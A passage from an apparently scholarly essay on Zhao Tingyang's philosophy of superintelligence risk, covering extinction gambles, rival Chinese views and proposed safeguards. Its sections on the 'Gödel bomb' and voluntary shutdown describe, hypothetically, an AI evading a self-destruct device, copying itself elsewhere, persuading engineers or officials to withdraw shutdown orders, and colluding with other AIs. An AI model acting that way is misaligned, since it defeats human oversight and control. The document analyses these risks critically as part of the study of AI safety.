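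Zhao accepts the point usually made in reply, that people have feared new technology before and have nearly always been better off for it, but he denies that this record is evidence about AI. He thinks technology has succeeded so far because it has never reached the point at which it could end human existence. Similarly, walking a hundred metres out on a frozen lake doesn't show whether the ice will hold in the middle. Zhao adds that AI and gene editing would make the future so different from anything people have lived through that their experience would no longer guide them.

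Zhao's own dates complicate this argument. He holds that technology first threatened everyone in 1945, and humanity has now lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. That is some evidence that people can survive close to the limit, though luck played a part, and nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, can't make plans.

Zhao judges such gambles by *shengsheng* (生生), the continued flourishing of life, an idea from the *Book of Changes* (*I Ching*), the ancient Chinese classic of divination and philosophy. Making things, *zuo* (作), is supposed to serve that end. Zhao prefers to read the oldest form of the character as a foot pressing a plough into the soil, though the most common view is that it shows someone making a shirt collar. His argument doesn't depend on this reading, only on the rule he draws from the classic that nobody should develop a technology capable of destroying the species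 or civilisation.

Zhao gives no figures, so the following numbers are invented purely as an illustration. Suppose a new technology has a 99% chance of bringing a benefit worth 100 and a 1% chance of ending humanity. The value of the bet depends on how large a loss extinction is:

| Loss if humanity ends | Expected value of the bet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99 − 50 = 49 | Accept |
| 9,900 | 99 − 99 = 0 | Indifferent |
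| 1,000,000 | 99 − 10,000 = −9,901 | Refuse |
| Unlimited | Unlimited loss | Refuse, whatever the benefit |

In the last row, the benefit no longer matters. A cure for every disease would not justify a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. Zhao's rule works the same way, because it forbids any technology *capable* of destroying humanity, however unlikely that is.

Unlimited progress means repeating the bet without end, and humanity's chance of survival falls each time. If every new technology carried the same 1% risk, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would be about 37% (0.99^100). But if people learned enough each time to halve the risk, the total risk would never exceed 2%.

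Treating extinction as an unlimited loss does not settle whether to build advanced AI, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could end humanity without it. If every chance of extinction counts as an unlimited loss, then building AI and refusing to build it are both unlimited losses, and comparing them gives no reason to prefer either. Zhao could say instead that people should take whichever course makes extinction least likely. But suppose that humanity faces a 3% risk without AI, and that AI would cut this to 1% while adding 1% of its own. The total risk with AI would be about 2%, so building it would be the better choice under this rule, even though the rule was meant to prevent that.

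This argument also fits poorly with the outcome Zhao expects, in which humans survive but lose their primacy. An unlimited loss is at least a plausible description of extinction, but a much less plausible one of survival without primacy, since people could still fall in love, bring up children and enjoy meals. To use the gamble against that outcome, Zhao would have to show that losing sovereignty is about as bad as dying out, and calling such a life spiritually empty does not show this.

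A more modest version of his argument withstands these objections. If superintelligence could cause a very large and permanent loss, and nobody knows the odds, there is a good case for waiting, because people can still build it later but may be unable to undo it once they have. This version doesn't require the loss to be infinite, but it supports delay and caution rather than the outright ban Zhao proposes.

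### Philosophers who are less alarmed

Chenyang Li's essay in the same 2020 volume, which the Berggruen Institute lists as "The AI Challenge and the End of Humanity", accepts much of Zhao's premise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Li agrees that humans will permanently lose their special status, but he thinks they have been losing it for centuries, as Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe and Darwin gave humans the same kind of origin as other animals. Rationality was almost the last distinction left, and engineers can now build machines to match any trait people claim as uniquely human. Li concludes that humans probably never had a distinctive essence, so they lose nothing real when AI disproves the idea. He expects humans to merge with the technology, and wants them to develop AI for human purposes and make it as ethical as they can.

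Li is more persuasive about human pride than about power, because Copernicus took away humanity's place at the centre without giving anything else the power to make decisions for people. Li's advice to make AI serve human purposes assumes that humans will stay in charge of it, which Zhao doubts. But if people merge with machines, Zhao's picture of two separate kinds of being, one above the other, becomes harder to maintain.

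In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", 2019), Han Shuifa (韩水法) of Peking University disputes another assumption he finds among pessimists, that AI will improve forever while humans stay as they are. He thinks people raise their own abilities by making AI, and that human evolution has not stopped. He imagines the first *Homo sapiens* debating whether to adopt cooked food, houses and clothes. The cautious ones could have objected that cooking would change their bodies and brains and produce some unusually clever individuals, which would increase inequality. If they had won the debate, nobody would be here to discuss AI. Han admits that humanity's future is uncertain but thinks a reasoned optimism is justified.

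Cooking, however, changed humans without creating a rival to them. The extinction of the Neanderthals after modern humans spread into their territory is closer to the case that worries Zhao. Han also argues that every advance in AI so far has been a human achievement, so if people stopped developing, AI would stop too and could not threaten them. That argument was reasonable in 2019, but AI systems now do part of the research that improves them.

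Han and Zhao disagree most about the remedy. Han expects gene editing and links between brains and computers to help people keep up, if everyone can have them. Zhao considers gene editing the other great gamble, fears it as much as superintelligence, and expects a small class to keep its benefits.

Song Bing's essay for Noema seeks to explain why China has seen less panic about AI than the West, without arguing that the danger is small. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans at the top of the universe. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a digital being could be another kind of super-being. Some scholars have begun to think of AI as a possible companion or friend. The *Book of Changes* teaches that change is the normal state of things. All three traditions also tell people to examine and improve themselves first, which suggests that the problem may lie with humans rather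 than the machine.

Song also mentions that many Chinese philosophers do not believe machines will surpass humans. This reason for calm is more fragile than the others, because a sufficiently capable machine would prove the belief wrong. Someone content to live beside a superior being would have no such reason to change their mind.

Zhao is the most alarmed of the four, though he draws on the same traditions. He finds in the *Book of Changes* a limit on what people may make, while Song finds a readiness to accept change. He agrees with her that humans are the source of the danger, and in 2020 he called them the most dangerous creatures on earth. He also blames the modern habit of treating humans as gods, a criticism that sounds close to her description of traditional thought.

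That puts Zhao in an awkward position, because he fears losing the same sovereignty he says modern people were wrong to claim. Li can accept the loss calmly because he thinks that sovereignty rested on a mistake. Zhao could reply that people can give up the ambition to be gods and still refuse to be ruled by one. That would be a fair reply, but he would then be defending much less than sovereignty over the world.

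## The safeguards Zhao proposed and the one he is reported to have dropped

People who gave up the ambition to be gods would still need some way to avoid being ruled by a machine. Zhao's 2018 essay sets out what Ding calls baseline safety conditions for superintelligence, and Ding lists three:

- Boundless energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and a superintelligence would not compete for it.
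- A self-destruct mechanism, a kind of bomb inside the AI that goes off if the AI tries to modify its own program.
- A tianxia system, because Zhao thought the danger also needed a political solution.

At least two of these three conditions were still in his 2022 book. Zhou reports that chapter 2 proposes self-destruct mechanisms to protect humanity's existence and a tianxia system to control capital and power. Zhou's summary leaves out the energy condition, but this is weak evidence that Zhao had dropped it. Chapter 2 of the 2026 English edition has the same title as the 2018 essay, so it is probably a version of that essay and may well contain all three conditions.

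### Enough energy for both

The energy condition removes a motive for conflict. People and computers both need energy, and if it is scarce, a machine that needs more has a reason to take it from people. With enough for both, the machine could get all it needed without doing so. This is the only one of Zhao's conditions that doesn't require anybody to control the machine or its makers, and people would want cheap, clean power anyway.

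It assumes that the machine's energy use has a limit. People use about 20 terawatts of energy from all sources, and the earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight. If total use by people and machines doubled every ten years, it would equal all that sunlight in about 130 years.

People and a superintelligence might also fight over things other than energy. A superintelligence would need land, metals and chip factories, and solar panels also take up land. Zhao's point about scarce goods such as power and status suggests a deeper problem. If a self-aware machine learned from people to want those goods, no amount of electricity would satisfy it. Abundant energy might even bring superintelligence sooner, because a shortage of electricity limits how many computers anyone can run.

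### The Gödel bomb

The self-destruct mechanism is meant to make rebellion fatal to the machine, without changing its motives. Such a device is called a "Gödel bomb" (哥德尔炸弹), and the link with Gödel is self-reference. Gödel gave every formula of arithmetic a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about formulas, including itself. A computer program is also a string of numbers, and an AI that can edit programs can edit its own, which would set off the bomb. The resemblance is loose, because Gödel's theorem is about what a system of rules can prove, not about how to stop a machine from changing its rules.

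Designers would have to decide what counts as a change. A simple trigger could compare the protected code with a stored copy and fire if a single character differed. That might work for a program like AlphaGo Zero, whose instruction to win is separate from the settings it learns. It would work less well for a language model, whose aims and knowledge are stored together in billions of numbers that all change during training. A trigger that guarded every number would make the model destroy itself as soon as it learned anything.

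A more ambitious trigger would look for changes in what the program does rather than in its code. But in 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can settle questions of this kind for every program. Designers could build a trigger that fires whenever its check is inconclusive, but it would destroy many harmless machines.

The basic objection to the bomb follows from Zhao's own 2019 paper on self-awareness. Zhao needs the bomb to work on an AI that can examine its own rules. Such an AI is also the most likely to find the bomb, because the bomb would be part of its system.

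An AI that found the bomb might still be unable to defuse it. If the trigger sat in separate hardware that the AI couldn't reach, knowing about it might even make the AI behave. But a clever machine could get round the device without touching its own code. It could write a new program with the same aims and no bomb and run it elsewhere, or talk an engineer into removing the device. Two machines could also disarm each other. Yang cites a related fear of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that AI agents plotting together will become the greatest source of risk. Nor would the bomb deter a machine that didn't mind being destroyed.

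Every developer would also have to install the bomb. A company that left it out would save money and avoid false alarms, which could be disastrous if a hospital or power grid depended on the AI. Even if the engineering works, an authority would have to make developers use the mechanism, so it still relies on Zhao's political condition.

### Whether Zhao gave it up

In September 2025, Yang reported in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* that the Gödel bomb was a thought experiment that its proposer had abandoned. The abstract doesn't name the proposer or give a date or reason for abandoning the idea. The proposer is probably Zhao, judging by the device in his 2018 essay, which fits the description. There is no known statement by Zhao that he gave up the idea, so the report is second-hand.

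Yang's opinion of the bomb seems to have changed during 2025. In April, Yang, Liu and Yan (2025), in *ASI*, still listed designing Gödel bombs among the philosophical responses to superintelligence. By November, Yang was writing that the bomb would fail. This doesn't show when Zhao changed his mind, if he did, because he could have dropped the idea years earlier without Yang hearing of it.

Zhao's publications of 2026 don't settle the matter. The English edition keeps a chapter with the old essay's title but places it among the essays from before ChatGPT, so he may have left it there even if he no longer held the idea. In his *Guangming Daily* interview that September, he said he wanted developers to build only specialised AI. He could have said this because he had concluded that nobody could contain a reflective machine, or because he still believed in the bomb but preferred never to need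 it.

If Zhao did abandon the safeguard, the most likely reason is the objection in his 2019 paper. The change would then be a correction within his theory, because he would be taking his own account of self-awareness more seriously than he had in 2018.

### A machine that switches itself off

Yang would rather have the machine switch itself off. He suggests that a superintelligence ordered to shut down might freeze in something like fear, copy itself elsewhere, or persuade people to withdraw the order. He proposes that it instead take "humans as ends" as its supreme principle and shut down voluntarily. The phrase recalls Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. Yang likens the machine's act to human self-sacrifice.

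This principle has one advantage over the bomb, which works against what the machine wants and so gives a clever machine a reason to get round it. A machine that really valued humans as ends would have no such reason, and might examine the principle and keep it, much as parents can think hard about why they love their children without deciding to stop.

But the objection still partly applies to Yang's proposal. A superintelligence in Zhao's sense can judge any of its rules, including the supreme one, and it might decide that humans do not deserve first place. Somebody would also have to instil the principle and check that the superintelligence had adopted it. Yang criticises superalignment, the project of keeping a superintelligence in line with human values, because it requires the weak to defeat the strong, but his own proposal seems to require the same.

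The principle can also conflict with the order to shut down. Suppose a superintelligence is running the ventilators in a thousand hospitals when an official tells it to stop. If it treats the patients as ends, it has a reason to refuse, or at least to argue, and Yang wants it to do neither. If Yang wants obedience every time, he needs a separate rule that puts obedience first, and the outcome would then depend on who gives the orders.

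A later paper from Yang's team, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026), proposes "intelligent contracts" between people and machines. Software would monitor the relationship for ethical friction, suspend any conflict and hand it to people to decide. The team contrasts this with contracts that states have made out of necessity, which a state may leave once it is strong enough. A superintelligence would be stronger than any state, so it would keep to the contract only as long as it found doing so worthwhile.

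### Whether a world order could come in time

The safeguard Zhao relies on most is political. According to Zhou, Zhao thinks only a tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks. In Zhou's reading, one main use of such a system is to provide a global authority that limits high-risk behaviour. Yang also cites Zhao's view that nobody can set limits on AI without global political cooperation, which ultimately makes AI a political problem. If superintelligence is a gamble with everyone's future, a ban in one country protects nobody while another country keeps developing it, and competing companies and governments each have a reason to continue.

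This is also the hardest condition to meet in time. In *A Political Philosophy of World*, Zhao (2008) called the world a "non-world", united only geographically, because it had no political institution that everyone accepted; it still has none. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) describes technology companies and research institutes racing to develop general AI and then superintelligence, while some scientists call for a temporary ban. A statement on superintelligence launched in October 2025 had more than 130,000 signatures by the following February, as Yang and colleagues note, but it is not binding.

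Binding rules are slow to take effect even where the institutions exist. The European Union has a parliament, courts and a law on AI, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start of the rules for high-risk systems to technical standards that were running late. A world authority would need agreement on such standards from governments that trust each other far less than EU members do.

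Zhao may be asking for more than he needs. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without needing a world government. They might agree on a treaty confined to superintelligence long before they agreed on tianxia. But manufacturers could find substitutes for those chemicals, whereas a state that gave up superintelligence might lose an advantage it could get no other way. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, the Soviet Union refused, and both built arsenals. Later treaties slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but left several states holding them. A similar result with superintelligence would be a failure by Zhao's standard, because a single superintelligence could be enough to bring about human self-destruction.

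In a 2019 interview with China Daily, Zhao was more hopeful, suggesting that new technology could help bring tianxia about. This is in some tension with the 2018 essay, in which the world order has to restrain technology. The two ideas are compatible if the helpful technology comes first. Better translation and communication, for example, might draw people together in time to create an authority that forbade superintelligence. If superintelligence came first and a state managed to control it, that state might impose a world order by force, but the result would be an empire rather than what Zhao means by an order without outsiders.

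### Who would hold the power

To stop a laboratory in California or Shenzhen from building a forbidden machine, a world authority would need inspectors, some control over chips and electricity, and force in case a government refused. Zhao describes tianxia as a system that goes beyond any particular entity, but particular people would have to command the inspectors. His historical model is the Zhou dynasty of ancient China, in which a royal house presided over many smaller states. Anyone proposing a modern version has to say who would take the place of the royal house. Americans and the Chinese are unlikely to accept each other's governments in that role.

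Philosophers questioned Zhao about the political theory in November 2019, at a Free University of Berlin discussion of the German edition of his book on tianxia. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, covers the system's basic principles, equality and democracy, human rights and duties, and the use of game theory.

Advanced AI makes the questions about democracy and rights more pressing. People can sometimes escape a bad government by moving abroad, but they could not escape a world authority that way. If it alone controlled the most powerful machines, they might never be able to remove it either. Zhao's proposal would then protect humanity from permanent rule by a machine but risk permanent rule by a few people. Dividing the authority's powers would make it safer for its subjects, but also easier for a determined state or company to defy. Zhao's argument depends on an authority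 that is strong enough to stop everyone else and still answerable to them, and no one has yet built one on that scale.

### The endorsement of June 2026

Zhao later wrote a recommendation for Yang's book *Artificial Superintelligence: Risks and Responses*. The recommendation appears in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). According to the accompanying overview, Yang considers the machine's autonomous logic the greatest threat and worries less about malice. Even a machine with human values might cause a "civilizational reset" by pursuing human goals without limit. Yang therefore wants to supplement technical measures with philosophical reflection and a contract between humans and machines.

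Zhao calls the book timely and of great value, but adds that "all response strategies have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective". Taken literally, this covers his own three conditions as well as Yang's proposals. The remark does not confirm that he dropped the Gödel bomb, since he could doubt a safeguard and still want it in place. He says people still need better solutions, and hopes humanity will have enough time to find them.
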